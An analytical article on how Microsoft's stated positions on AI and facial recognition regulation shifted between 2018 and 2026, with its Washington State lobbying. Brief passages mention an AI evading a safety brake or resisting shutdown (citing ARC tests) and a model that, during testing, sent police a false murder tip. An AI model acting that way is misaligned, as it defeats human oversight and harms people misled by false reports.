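# How Microsoft's position on AI regulation changed in its On the Issues blog, 2018–2025

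## The blog and its calls for regulation, 2018–2023

Microsoft sets out its positions on law, public policy and social questions in its blog, Microsoft On the Issues. Brad Smith, now the company's vice chair and president, started the blog in January 2009, when he was general counsel, and has signed many of its posts since. In 2018 he used it to ask governments for laws on facial recognition, software that identifies a person by comparing an image of the face with stored images. In 2023 he went much further and asked for government licences for the most powerful AI models and for the datacenters that host them. By 2025 the posts focused on infrastructure investment and American competitiveness, and in 2026 Smith returned to binding safety rules.

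Microsoft has always used the blog to influence policy as well as to inform readers. In *Welcome to Microsoft On The Issues*, Smith (2009) wrote that the company wanted a larger part in "discussions that propel policy-making", and promised to outline the policies that would give the next wave of computing "the greatest chance of success". He introduced the first regular post, on job training, by asking that such training be a major part of that year's economic stimulus package.

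Many people besides Smith sign posts on the blog. An archive page from 2014, on which Microsoft described the blog's subject as "legal, public policy and citizenship topics", lists posts by company lawyers, a vice president for US government affairs, the chief privacy officer and the blog's editors. The subjects vary widely. In the spring of 2021, Microsoft published Smith's objections to a new election law in Georgia a week before his post on job skills. Some posts criticize commercial rivals, such as "The limits of Google's openness", from August 2013.

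A signed post is good evidence of the position Microsoft wanted to present to lawmakers, customers and its own staff on a given date, but poor evidence of how hard the company would push for that position, what its lobbyists asked for in private, or whether it would still hold that position if a bill threatened one of its products. A subject's absence from the posts is even harder to interpret, because the company may have changed its mind or the subject may have left the news.

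### Facial recognition, 2018

A dispute over Microsoft's contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) led to the company's first request for a law on facial recognition. In January 2018, Microsoft had published a marketing post about the contract that mentioned ICE's possible use of facial recognition. A tweet drew wide attention to the post in June, during the national controversy over the separation of immigrant children from their families at the southern border, and some people called on Microsoft to cancel the contract. Smith replied in a blog post on 13 July (Microsoft, 2018). He wrote that the contract covered email, calendars, messaging and document management, not facial recognition, and that Microsoft had not worked on any government project to separate families.

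Smith then turned from the contract to the law, writing that it made more sense for an elected government to regulate companies than for "unelected companies to regulate such a government". He also argued that if one company refuses to sell, a government can buy from another, so only a common rule changes what governments do. He compared the case with the car industry, which resisted regulation for decades before seat belts and air bags became common. The reasoning is sound within limits, but it also suited Microsoft, because it answered a demand that the company drop a customer with a call for Congress to act. Smith accepted that Microsoft had some responsibility in the meantime, and reported that it had already turned down some customers' requests for facial recognition where it saw greater risks to human rights.

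In July he asked Congress only for a bipartisan commission of experts, like the one that studied the attacks of 11 September 2001, to advise on what laws the country needed. He also listed eight questions for lawmakers without answering them, including whether people should oversee police use of facial recognition, whether the law should set a minimum level of accuracy, whether shops should have to post notices, and whether companies should need consent before they collect images of faces.

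Five months later, in Microsoft's *Facial recognition: It's time for action*, published on 6 December 2018, Smith dropped the idea of a commission and asked governments to start passing laws in 2019. He named three problems: biased outcomes, intrusions into privacy, and mass surveillance by governments.

He wanted duties on both sellers and users of the software to counter bias. Sellers would have to document what their systems can and cannot do, in terms customers and consumers understand, and let independent groups test the systems for accuracy and unfair bias and publish the results. Microsoft could expect to do well in such tests, since its algorithms had ranked at or near the top of 127 in an evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the month before. An organisation using the software would need a qualified person to review the results before any final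 decision in a "consequential" case, meaning one that could cause bodily or emotional harm or affect someone's rights, freedom or privacy.

Smith asked for less on privacy. Shops and others that use the software to identify consumers would have to post a conspicuous notice, and anyone who then entered the premises or kept using a website that displayed one would be treated as having consented. Smith wrote that people could "vote with their feet", but that is harder when they have few alternatives, as in a town with only one pharmacy. He acknowledged that consumer groups would want stronger rules and that Europe already had them, but preferred that the United States take one quick step and learn from it.

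The third set of rules would have let the police use facial recognition for ongoing surveillance of a specified person in public places only with a court order, or in an emergency involving imminent danger of death or serious injury. Smith based this on *Carpenter v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held in June 2018 that the government needs a warrant for phone records that show where someone has been. He argued that faces deserve the same protection as phones. The proposal was narrower than this comparison suggests, because it covered only "ongoing" surveillance. The police could still run a single search of a suspect's photograph against a database without going to a judge.

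Smith's case for acting quickly rested on competition. Without a law, he argued, companies face a "race to the bottom" in which each must choose between "social responsibility and market success", because careful sellers lose contracts to less careful rivals. A law that binds every seller sets a minimum standard, and companies then compete above it. How far this protects a careful seller depends on how strict the standard is. In the same post, Smith announced six principles for Microsoft's own work. The last was that the company would not deploy facial recognition where it believed the use put democratic freedoms at risk. That promise could rule out sales that the proposed law would permit, and a less scrupulous rival could still take those sales.

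Smith's proposals would have left many uses of facial recognition legal. He wrote that he did not want to deprive stores of the technology and that Microsoft was helping them use it. He praised a police trial in New Delhi that had identified almost 3,000 missing children in four days, and a bank's design for cash machines that check a customer's face. He did not propose a ban or a moratorium (a halt to government use until set conditions are met). He promised to press the subject in selected states, and Washington, Microsoft's home state, passed a facial recognition law in 2020.

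### Licences for models and datacenters, 2023

Facial recognition does one job. GPT-4, which Microsoft's partner OpenAI released in March 2023, does many, and it belongs to a class that the industry calls foundation models: large AI models, trained on broad data, that companies adapt to many uses. The most capable go by the name of frontier models. On 25 May 2023 Smith proposed a way to regulate them in a post on the blog, *How Do We Best Govern AI?*, which is also the foreword to a much longer report, Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023). The report has five points:

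1. Build on safety frameworks that governments have already written, above all NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. Microsoft suggested an executive order under which companies selling AI to the US government for critical decisions would have to attest that they follow it.
2. Require safety brakes, mechanisms that let people slow or stop an AI system, wherever AI controls critical infrastructure.
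3. Write a wider body of law that follows the way in which companies build AI, with separate duties for applications, models and datacenters.
4. Promote transparency, through a public register of high-risk systems among other things, and give academic researchers and nonprofit organisations access to AI.
5. Form partnerships between governments and companies to use AI against the problems that technology brings, such as faked videos.

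Most of the new law falls under the second and third points. The third divides AI into layers and gives each a different treatment.

| Layer | What it contains | Main duties proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | The programs people use, such as ChatGPT or Bing Chat | Obey existing law |
| Models | The most capable foundation models | Obtain a licence, test before release, monitor afterwards |
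| Datacenters | The computers that train and run those models | Obtain a licence, protect the models, keep a second safety brake |

Microsoft thought existing law would mostly be enough for AI applications. For example, a bank may not discriminate by race or sex when it grants mortgages, even if software makes the decision. Regulators would need more AI experts, and new law would have to cover labels for AI-made images, video and audio, but nobody would need permission to launch an ordinary AI product.

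For the models, however, Microsoft asked for a licensing scheme run by a new agency, endorsing a call for licences that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made to Congress the week before. A developer would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous or unexpected capabilities, submit the model to long testing by internal and external experts, and pass several checkpoints along the way. How widely the developer could release the model would depend on its assessed risk. The developer would have to keep monitoring the model after release, and would share important developments with the regulator throughout the process.

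Microsoft wanted to require such a licence only for a small number of very advanced models, and conceded that nobody yet had a good way to identify them. The amount of computing power used in training is easy to measure, but it is a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to get more from the same machines. Microsoft suggested starting with a threshold based on computing power anyway, and moving soon to one based on dangerous capabilities.

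It was less clear when a developer would need permission. The report refers to a licence "to develop or deploy" a model. In a speech in Washington on the day of publication, reported by the technology news site GeekWire, Smith described a check before deployment and summed up, "AI will require a license." The difference matters because a regulator who can refuse only deployment cannot stop a dangerous model from being trained, and has to trust the developer to protect it from theft and from misuse by its own staff. GeekWire also noted that licensing could shield established companies from new competitors.

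Microsoft proposed licensing datacenters as a means of enforcement. It pointed out that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can easily move them between countries, while buildings full of specialised chips stay where they are. To get a licence, a datacenter operator would have to meet cybersecurity, physical security and safety design standards, and possibly show that it complied with export controls. Once licensed, the operator would exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator, and would have to be able to step in if an AI system controlling infrastructure went wrong. It might also have to report any customer whose computing use looked like a large training run.

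Part of this came from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to establish who they are dealing with. Microsoft extended the idea to "KY3C", which covered the cloud, the customer and the content. Developers of powerful models would have to use only licensed datacenters. In sensitive cases, the company dealing directly with a customer would have to know who that customer is. Content that AI has made or altered should carry labels so that the public can recognize it.

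### How a safety brake would work

Microsoft took the image of the brake from Elisha Otis, who in 1854 had his elevator's cable cut in front of a New York crowd to show that a safety brake would catch the car. Cities later required such brakes in their building codes. Microsoft's report sets out four steps for doing the same with AI. The invented case below applies them to a city's power grid, one of the company's own examples of critical infrastructure.

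Suppose a utility wants an AI system to balance electricity supply and demand across a city and to open and close circuits by itself. The government would first decide whether the system is high-risk. Microsoft offered four criteria as a starting point, and this system meets them all: it acts on a large network, controls physical equipment, works at least partly without human direction, and could cause large-scale harm if it failed, since a blackout would affect hospitals and traffic lights. The utility's customer service chatbot would not be classed as high-risk.

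The second step requires the developer to design the brake into the system. The software must detect unintended behaviour and be able to disengage. Here that might mean a separate program that compares each switching order with fixed limits and hands control to the engineers when an order breaks them. The third step requires the utility to test the components and the whole system under the conditions in which it will run, keep monitoring it, and be able to prove that people remain in control. Under the fourth step, the utility may run the system only in a licensed datacenter, either a cloud company's or its own if it qualifies. If the system uses one of the most capable foundation models, that model's developer needs a licence as well.

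If the AI system starts to cut off substations during a heat wave for no reason the engineers can see, the built-in brake should detect this, disconnect the AI and return control of the switches to people. If that brake fails, the datacenter operator stops the system from outside.

The elevator comparison is imperfect here because a stopped elevator is safe, whereas a power grid needs someone to run it at all times. The brake therefore helps only if trained people and older control systems are ready to take over. Microsoft expected the utility, the datacenter operator and the regulators to coordinate closely, but did not specify in its four steps who may order the second stop or how fast the handover must be.

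Microsoft addressed one deeper objection, that an AI system that exceeded human capabilities might foresee the brake and work around it. It replied that outside experts from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found neither capable enough to evade human oversight or resist being shut down. Those tests covered models from early 2023, and for later ones Microsoft relied on further testing and on the licences.

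### From Brussels to the Senate

Smith promoted the five points abroad, with some changes. In Brussels in June, as the European Union was finishing its AI Act, he supported the act's approach of stricter rules for riskier systems (Smith, *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, 2023). He kept the safety brakes and the licensed datacenters, but now mentioned licences for models only as part of a voluntary code for the G7 group of rich democracies, which signatories would then write into their own systems. Microsoft presented the blueprint again in October in *Advancing AI governance in Japan* (2023).

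Smith made his most formal statement on 12 September 2023, when he testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. Microsoft put his written testimony on the blog the same day. The two senators had just released an outline for a law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. The outline would require companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses, to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing their data and reporting harmful incidents, and the body could audit the companies.

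Smith (2023), in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, called the framework "a strong and positive step" and wrote of its licensing regime that "Microsoft supports this approach". He repeated the four steps for safety brakes and the case for licensing datacenters. But he was more cautious about the details than Microsoft had been in May. In its report, Microsoft had called monitoring after release "essential", while Smith wrote in his testimony that it "may also help". He was also less definite about notice of large training runs, writing that a licensing regime "may require" it. He asked the senators to think carefully about the effect on open source models, which anyone can download and change.

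Smith told the senators that their framework recognised the need for safety brakes, but in their text the phrase covers notice to people when AI makes decisions about them and a right to human review, not switching off a machine that runs a power grid. The senators also wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue. Smith praised the framework's protections for consumers and civil rights in general terms but did not mention private lawsuits.

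The senators' example of a high-risk use was facial recognition. Smith was therefore endorsing a framework under which developers of that technology would need a licence, which he had not asked for in 2018. Under his 2018 proposals, anyone could have built a facial recognition system without government permission, and the duties would have begun when a company sold it or a shop or police force started using it. That approach suits a technology whose uses lawmakers can list, but not a general model. Microsoft admitted in the 2023 report that it had sometimes discovered the outer limits of a model's abilities only after a controlled release to users. It therefore called for the few companies that build such models, and the datacenters that host them, to get permission in advance.

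For everyone else, the 2023 proposals were in some ways lighter. In 2018 Smith wanted new laws for particular uses and human review of each consequential decision, but by 2023 he was mostly content to apply laws that already covered organizations such as banks and employers. His view of hosting changed the most. In July 2018 he wrote that a company finds it difficult to control customers who build their own facial recognition on its general computing services. Five years later he proposed that datacenter owners be required, in sensitive cases, to know who those customers are.

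## The posts on investment and competition, and the return to safety rules, 2024–2026

Less than fourteen months after Smith told the Senate that Microsoft supported licences for powerful AI models, he signed a post that made different requests. *AI for startups* (Nadella, Smith and colleagues, 2024) appeared on 1 November 2024, four days before the US presidential election. The other signatories were Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups. The four wrote that governments should regulate AI only where the benefits outweigh the costs, and that the costs should include the burden of bureaucracy on startups. They wanted the law to focus on how people apply and misuse the technology.

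The licences proposed in 2023 would have applied to developers before any misuse occurred. A law against misuse applies afterwards, to the person who misused the technology. If a fraudster clones a voice to empty a bank account, for example, the police pursue the fraudster, and the developer of the voice software needs no licence. A country can have both kinds of law, but a licence is a barrier to entry. The four men did not mention licences, but they asked lawmakers to avoid "new barriers to business formation".

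They also asked regulators to protect open source models. In his 2023 testimony, Smith had only asked senators to think carefully about them. The stronger request is hard to reconcile with the earlier plan for developers to keep monitoring their models after release, because they cannot monitor or recall a model once others have their own copies. The rest of the list covered public datasets for AI developers, public investment in AI, government purchasing from startups, training for workers, and a "right to learn", under which copyright should not stop companies from training AI on published work.

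The joint post reflects what the two firms could agree on, and the signatories said they did not agree on everything. Still, its date shows that Microsoft had dropped licensing from its message before Donald Trump won.

### Requests to a new government, 2025

Smith addressed the incoming administration in Microsoft's *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025), published on 3 January, the first day of the new Congress and, as GeekWire noted, two weeks before Trump's second term. Smith wrote that Microsoft was on track to spend about $80 billion on AI datacenters in its 2025 fiscal year, more than half of it in the United States. He wanted the government to spend more on basic research, adopt a national strategy to teach Americans to use AI, and help sell American AI abroad. He presented these proposals as extensions of an executive order on AI that Trump had approved in 2019.

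Smith based his case for exports on the history of telecommunications equipment. American and European firms led that market until Huawei, with subsidies from the Chinese government, won over much of the developing world. By 2020 the first Trump administration was struggling with the security risks of Huawei's 5G equipment. Smith expected AI to follow the same course. A country that builds on one supplier's technology tends to stay with it, so the fastest exporter would probably win, and delay in Washington would help China.

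In the same post Smith warned against slowing American companies with "heavy-handed regulations". He probably had limits on chip sales in mind at least as much as safety law, because the warning comes at the end of the passage on exports, and in the next sentence he writes that the country "instead needs a pragmatic export control policy". Quoted alone, the warning would sound like a rejection of everything he had proposed in 2023. But a few paragraphs earlier he had praised regulatory cooperation among democracies and encouraged Trump to build on recent AI diplomacy, including the work of the G7.

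Even so, Smith's long post about what the government should do on AI over the next four years did not mention licences or safety brakes. He discussed safety mainly as a selling point, writing that American companies had invested heavily in making AI more trustworthy than most Chinese products.

Ten days later the outgoing Biden administration announced the AI diffusion rule, an export rule that Smith would oppose for the next few months. According to GZERO Media's *Did Biden's chip rules go too far*, the rule divided countries into three tiers. Close allies such as Canada and the United Kingdom could buy advanced American AI chips with few limits. China, Russia and other rivals could buy none. Many countries in between, including India, Switzerland and Israel, faced caps on how many they could order.

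Smith answered on 27 February in Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. He asked the new administration to stop putting friendly countries in the middle tier and to abolish the caps. He argued that customers in countries such as Poland or Singapore will not commit to an American cloud company unless they are confident they can buy more computing power later, and will turn to China. According to Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs* (2025), he also wrote that Beijing was already using the rules to argue that countries could not rely on the United States.

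The argument has a gap, because Smith had written in January that China was offering developing countries access to "scarce chips", and a supplier short of chips cannot easily take over large orders. Microsoft also had a direct interest in the outcome, since it ran datacenters in many of the capped countries and had announced a $700 million expansion in Poland the week before.

However, Smith wanted to keep the rule's requirement that advanced chips go only to certified, secure datacenters, along with strict duties on the operators to stop chips from reaching China and to keep adversaries from using advanced AI services. He also asked for more resources for the Commerce Department so that it could approve applications faster and enforce the rule better. This is the closest he came in these texts to the datacenter licences of 2023. But he had wanted those licences partly as a second brake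 on dangerous AI systems, whereas in 2025 he defended security standards as a way to keep American technology from China.

On 8 May Smith testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, alongside witnesses from OpenAI and the chip and cloud companies AMD and CoreWeave. Smith, in *Winning the AI race*, asked the federal government to:

- speed up permits for energy and grid projects, with predictable timelines and one agency in charge;
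- put apprenticeship money and tax incentives into skilled trades, since he estimated that the country would need half a million new electricians within ten years;
- spend more on basic research, and open government datasets to companies and universities that train AI;
- support AI teaching in schools and community colleges, and use AI more in government itself;
- remove the caps from the diffusion rule and keep its security standards.

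The Commerce Department announced later that month that it would rescind the rule.

Smith's 2025 testimony divided AI into nearly the same layers as the 2023 blueprint. He called them applications, platform and infrastructure, with foundation models at the center of the platform. The blueprint had proposed legal duties for each layer, but the testimony explained what each needed to grow. Smith said only that the government's role as a regulator was "critical", in a sentence that also covered its role as a customer.

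Part of the difference comes from what Smith was invited to discuss. In 2023 two senators asked him about their own plan for licences, whereas the notice for the 2025 hearing referred to an "AI race". That cannot be the full explanation, because Smith had chosen much the same themes in January, when he was not answering a committee. He was still using the January title in July, for a talk at CSIS, a Washington think tank on whose board he sits (transcript in CSIS, *The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith*, 2025).

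### A count of Smith's posts

The blog's index of authors gives a rough check on whether these three texts were typical of Smith's writing that year. A copy from June 2026 lists seven posts under his name between 4 September and 9 December 2025. Four announce datacenters or national investments: $30 billion in the United Kingdom, a datacenter in Wisconsin, $15.2 billion in the United Arab Emirates and $19 billion in Canada. Two concern AI training for teachers and students, and one is titled "Update on ongoing Microsoft review". None of the titles mentions a law. By August 2026, Microsoft had dropped the "review" post from the index, leaving six.

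Seven titles are a small sample, and they show little about what Smith asked for in the posts. Microsoft also filed the post on the Emirates under "Responsible AI", so Smith may have discussed safeguards there, although that category is loose enough to include a post about the company's taxes. Counting only Smith's posts also leaves out his colleagues, who wrote much of what the company published on safety. The posts that Microsoft tagged "artificial intelligence" include its 2025 report on responsible AI and a September 2024 update on intimate image abuse, as well as the investment news.

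Microsoft also kept asking for certain laws. In July 2024 Smith urged Congress to pass a "deepfake fraud statute" against people who use AI-made fakes to cheat others. In March 2025, between the post on chips and the Senate testimony, the company published proposals on abusive AI-generated content in the European Union. Laws of this type fit the formula of November 2024, because they deal with misuse and don't require anyone to get permission to build a model. In 2025 Microsoft did not discuss control over the most capable models before their release.

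### Smith's statements in 2026

In February 2026 Smith seemed to move further from regulation. Hersey (2026), reporting from the India AI Impact Summit for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that Smith believes AI companies can behave well without a law requiring it, for example on child safety and the future of work. Smith said companies know what is right while governments are still debating legislation. He may have meant only that companies should not wait for parliaments, as he had also said in 2018. But his 2018 warning about a "race to the bottom" applies to child safety too, because age checks and limits on chatbot topics cost money and put off some customers.

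Microsoft also opened its models to more outside testing. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that in May 2026 the company made agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, government bodies that evaluate advanced models. Such agreements cover only the companies that sign them. The work with the US center would look for unexpected behaviour, ways to misuse the models and ways they fail. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026*, a 1 September blog post by its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, described further work with such institutes and a new alliance with 18 universities to study priority risks.

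By July Smith was complaining about the absence of rules. The month before, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a cybersecurity risk. Officials then pressed OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, quoted Smith as calling the result "regulation without transparent or complete rules". Smith thought the government had been right to act on what it knew about Anthropic's model, and agreed that somebody needs to assess frontier models before release. But he objected that officials had only export controls to use, which legal experts said were not designed for this purpose, and that companies could not plan around them.

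In that interview Smith advised the government "don't be heavy-handed, but have enough of a touch" to do what is necessary. In January 2025 he had only warned against heavy-handed regulation. His commercial argument had hardly changed. He told Nolan that foreign customers will not buy American services unless they are sure the supply will continue. In 2025 this was a reason to lift the caps on chips. After Washington had taken a model off the market worldwide, it became a reason to write clear rules for frontier models. The two aims are compatible for a company that sells AI in dozens of countries.

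In October Smith set out specific proposals, first on a BBC podcast released on the 11th. *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) summarised three of them.

1. Any AI system that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure should have a safety brake, or emergency brake. Both the companies that run the models and the cloud infrastructure underneath should have one.
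2. The law should require incident reports. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) breaks loose and gets into someone's computers, the victims should hear about it, as they already do after a data breach.
3. Government evaluators should examine frontier models before release, as inspectors and certifiers do with milk and passenger aircraft.

Smith called the third measure the most important, but he was less definite about it. Constantin describes the issue as "whether" evaluators should sign off a model, although the article's summary says that Smith wants them to. Evaluators could stop a release if their sign-off were required, but if they only published findings, the developer would still decide. The comparison with milk also assumes that the hardest step has been done. Dairy inspectors know which bacteria to look for and how many are too many, but evaluators of frontier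 models have no settled list of dangerous capabilities and no agreed limits. Microsoft had already met this difficulty in its 2023 plan for licences.

The first proposal repeats the 2023 plan almost exactly, including the second brake in the datacenter. The second proposal is more specific than anything Microsoft had proposed before. It responded to security incidents that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused during testing. Constantin mentions one in which an Anthropic model sent the police a false tip about a murder. Under Smith's proposal, a company would have a right to know if an agent had entered its systems, whatever the developer preferred.

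Smith told the BBC that voluntary pledges, such as a recent accord at the White House, were a good step but no longer enough. He wanted the United Kingdom to lead because he considered its AI Security Institute the best in the world at testing models, and because the US government is less suspicious of Britain than of the European Union. A British test would bind an American developer only if other governments relied on it or if Britain barred untested models from its market.

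Two days after the podcast, he repeated the message in Dublin on the eve of an international AI summit. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026), an AFP news report, quotes him as saying that industry and governments must "act with urgency". The Irish Times' *AI's impact on jobs market may take 25 years to play out* (2026) reported from the summit that he wanted the industry regulated to keep people safe.

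Smith made these proposals in interviews and at a summit, and little about them appears on the blog. A copy of Microsoft's *Responsible AI* category from 24 November 2026 has three posts from October, on teaching people what to trust, the future of education, and AI courses in public libraries. It has no posts from November, and none on brakes, incident reports or approval before release. Microsoft could have published the proposals elsewhere on the blog, but a reader would expect to find them in this category. In 2023, by contrast, the company published its blueprint, a long report and Smith's Senate testimony within four months.

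### The requests compared

The table covers the two facial recognition posts from 2018, the blueprint and Senate testimony from 2023, the three texts from January to May 2025, and Smith's statements from October 2026.

| Request | 2018 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or approval before release | Not mentioned | Asked for | Not mentioned | Asked for, as government evaluation |
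| Safety brake | Not mentioned | Asked for | Not mentioned | Asked for |
| Independent testing | Asked for, for facial recognition | Asked for | Not mentioned | Asked for, by government evaluators |
| Incident reporting | Not mentioned | Asked for, by backing the senators' framework | Not mentioned | Asked for |
| Support for infrastructure and skills | Not mentioned | Asked for in part, as access to AI for researchers and nonprofits | Asked for | Not mentioned |

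No entry is marked "opposed". Smith attacked one rule by name in 2025, the cap on chip exports, but it is not among these requests. His warning about heavy-handed regulation was too general to count as opposition to any of them.

The 2025 column shows Microsoft's priorities. Three times in five months Smith told a new government what it should do about AI, and each time he left out the measures that he had described to the Senate less than two years before. "Not mentioned" does not mean "withdrawn", however, and Smith never wrote in 2025 that Microsoft had changed its mind about licences or brakes. Similarly, his silence about datacenters and skills in October 2026 does not mean that the company had stopped wanting help with them, as he had signed posts on AI infrastructure and on jobs earlier that year. Microsoft lost nothing by omitting the measures in 2025 because no one was asking it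 to support or oppose a licence, but a company has to be more definite when a legislature is considering a bill.

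## What Microsoft lobbied for

Early in 2019, a few weeks after Smith had asked governments to pass laws on facial recognition, the Washington State legislature took up two bills on the subject, and Microsoft had to choose between them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had drafted one, a moratorium on use by state and local government. According to Biometric Update's *Dueling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*, agencies could not use the software until, among other conditions, the state attorney general reported that it was equally accurate for people of different skin colours, genders and ages.

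Microsoft lobbied against the moratorium. One of its lawyers told a committee that the moratorium would block beneficial uses by government, and the state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs agreed. In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher known for her work on bias in facial analysis software, had asked Smith about a moratorium on police use, and he had declined to support one.

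Microsoft backed the other bill, a data privacy bill sponsored by Senator Reuven Carlyle. GeekWire reported that it would have required notices wherever companies used facial recognition in public places, opened the software to outside testing, and made public agencies get a warrant before tracking individuals. Smith had asked for all three measures in December. He expected the law to become a de facto global standard because it would bind both Microsoft and Amazon.

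According to a Wired article reproduced in MacSurfer's *Microsoft Looms Over the Privacy Debate in Its Home State*, Microsoft helped draft the bill, which passed the state Senate. The company turned against the House version after legislators added a requirement for companies to certify, before deployment, that their technology worked equally well for all skin tones and genders. The two chambers could not agree on a text, and the bill failed.

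Smith's December proposals relied on published test results to steer customers away from bad products, while the House amendment set a standard that products would have had to meet. Microsoft's objection was reasonable, since a strict reading of "equally well" might have kept every product off the market. But the company was willing to go without a law that year rather than accept the amendment.

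### SB 6280

In January 2020 Carlyle and his colleagues divided the work between two bills, a new privacy bill covering private companies and Senate Bill 6280 covering state and local government. Senator Joe Nguyen, the lead sponsor of SB 6280, was a program manager at Microsoft. At the first hearing he sat on the dais while Ryan Harkins, the company's senior director of public policy, spoke in favour of the bill.

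Washington's legislators work part-time, and Nguyen told Wired that he would love not to need the Microsoft job but had "three kids and a mortgage". He said that his concern was misuse of the technology and that the bill needed many votes besides his. In a statement from the Washington Senate Democrats, he accused the companies that make the software of caring only about profit. He still had a conflict of interest, because he was sponsoring rules that his employer had publicly requested. Wired found that the facial recognition provisions of the two bills mostly matched Microsoft's 2018 suggestions.

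The Senate passed SB 6280 by 30 votes to 18, and the House then toughened it. According to the Washington House of Representatives' *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020), the version of 6 March also covered private companies, which would have needed people's consent before adding their faces to a database. Anyone injured by a violation could have sued for at least $7,500. Public agencies already using the software would have had to stop until they complied, and an elected or equivalent body would have had to approve each new use.

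Six days later both chambers passed a final text without any of these provisions. The privacy bill had meanwhile failed, largely because legislators disagreed about whether residents should be able to sue, according to the law firm Orrick's *Tale of Two Acts* (2020). The new law therefore did not cover private companies' use of facial recognition. Governor Jay Inslee signed SB 6280 on 31 March 2020, but vetoed a task force with seats for community groups because the budget did not fund it.

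The table compares Smith's December 2018 requests with the enacted law, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020).

| Request in December 2018 | Result in SB 6280 |
|---|---|
| Sellers explain what their software can and cannot do | Enacted in part: the agency must publish this, for its own system |
| Sellers allow independent tests for accuracy and bias | Enacted for sellers to public agencies, who must also plan a remedy within 90 days if tests find material unfair differences |
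| Trained people review consequential decisions | Enacted for public agencies only |
| Users remain bound by discrimination law | Enacted for public agencies, as a ban on singling people out by race, religion, political views and similar traits |
| Shops and websites post notices, and customers who proceed have consented | Dropped |
| Police need a court order for ongoing surveillance, except in emergencies | Enacted, and extended to live identification |

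The law went further than Smith's requests. An agency must hold at least three community meetings before it adopts the software. An agency that has used the software on a criminal defendant must tell the defendant before trial, and police may not treat a match as the sole basis for probable cause. The law also has gaps. Agencies with existing contracts do not have to produce the public report until they renew those contracts. Like Smith's proposal, the law lets police run a single search of a database without a warrant.

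Microsoft's support may have weakened as the House amended the bill. At the first House committee hearing, legislative staff recorded Microsoft's lobbyist, Irene Plenefisch, as a witness in support. A few days later, after that committee had amended the bill, she appeared before the appropriations committee, and staff listed all the testimony under "other". This evidence is thin, but it fits with what happened in 2019.

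### Whether to use it, or how

The ACLU also opposed SB 6280. Within a week of Smith's December 2018 post, ACLU of Washington's *The best way to prevent a surveillance state is not to build* (2018) had agreed with him about the dangers but rejected his remedy. In its response to the new law, the ACLU of Washington argued that weak rules "threaten to legitimize the infrastructural expansion of powerful face surveillance technology". Once a legislature has set conditions for using a technology, agencies can buy it with the law's approval, and a later ban becomes harder to win.

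It also criticized particular provisions. An agency may use facial recognition in deciding whether someone gets housing, health care or food if a trained person can overrule the result. People tend to defer to a computer's output, so the reviewer may add little protection. An agency that ignores the law also faces no consequences. This last criticism is strong because the House version let people go to court and the final law did not. Smith's December 2018 post did not propose any means of enforcement either.

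Agencies can identify people in a crowd in real time only with a warrant or in an emergency, so the ACLU overstated one point when it wrote that they could watch whole crowds at stadiums or places of worship without restriction. Police can search footage of a crowd afterwards for a face without meeting either condition, as long as they do not go on to trace that person's movements.

Smith defended the law in Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*, published the day Inslee signed it. He praised legislators for focusing "not just on whether facial recognition should be used, but how". Opponents at the February hearing had asked that communities decide "if, not just how". Smith argued that earlier debates, including Washington's in 2019, had stalled over whether to ban the technology. He said regulation allowed its benefits, such as finding missing people, while limiting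 its risks. He disclosed that Nguyen worked at Microsoft, and thanked Representative Debra Entenman, who had sponsored a moratorium bill that year.

The two sides were comparing the law with different alternatives. SB 6280 restrains the police compared with having no law on facial recognition, but it permits uses that the moratorium before legislators in both years would have barred. Smith's account of the deadlock also omits Microsoft's part in it. The company had fought the moratorium and then opposed the amended version of the bill it had helped to write.

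Microsoft took the approach to other states. Quartz reported that legislators in California, Maryland, Idaho and South Dakota took up bills with nearly identical language on human review, again under lobbying pressure from the company. Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a Microsoft lobbyist gave Hawaii legislators a draft of the Washington bill in late 2019. Nguyen didn't introduce that bill until January 2020, so Microsoft apparently had a draft before it was public. Hawaii's legislators turned to a moratorium instead.

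In California, an ACLU-led coalition defeated the bill in June 2020. A few days later, Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to the police for now, and the ACLU (2020) called on the company to stop promoting laws that would allow police to use the technology.

### The European Union's AI Act

Microsoft's record on general AI laws is harder to establish, because more of its lobbying went through associations and private meetings. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems by use and set no separate duties for general-purpose models. According to a 2023 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, when legislators moved to add such duties, Microsoft and Google argued that the burden should fall mainly on companies that used the models for risky purposes.

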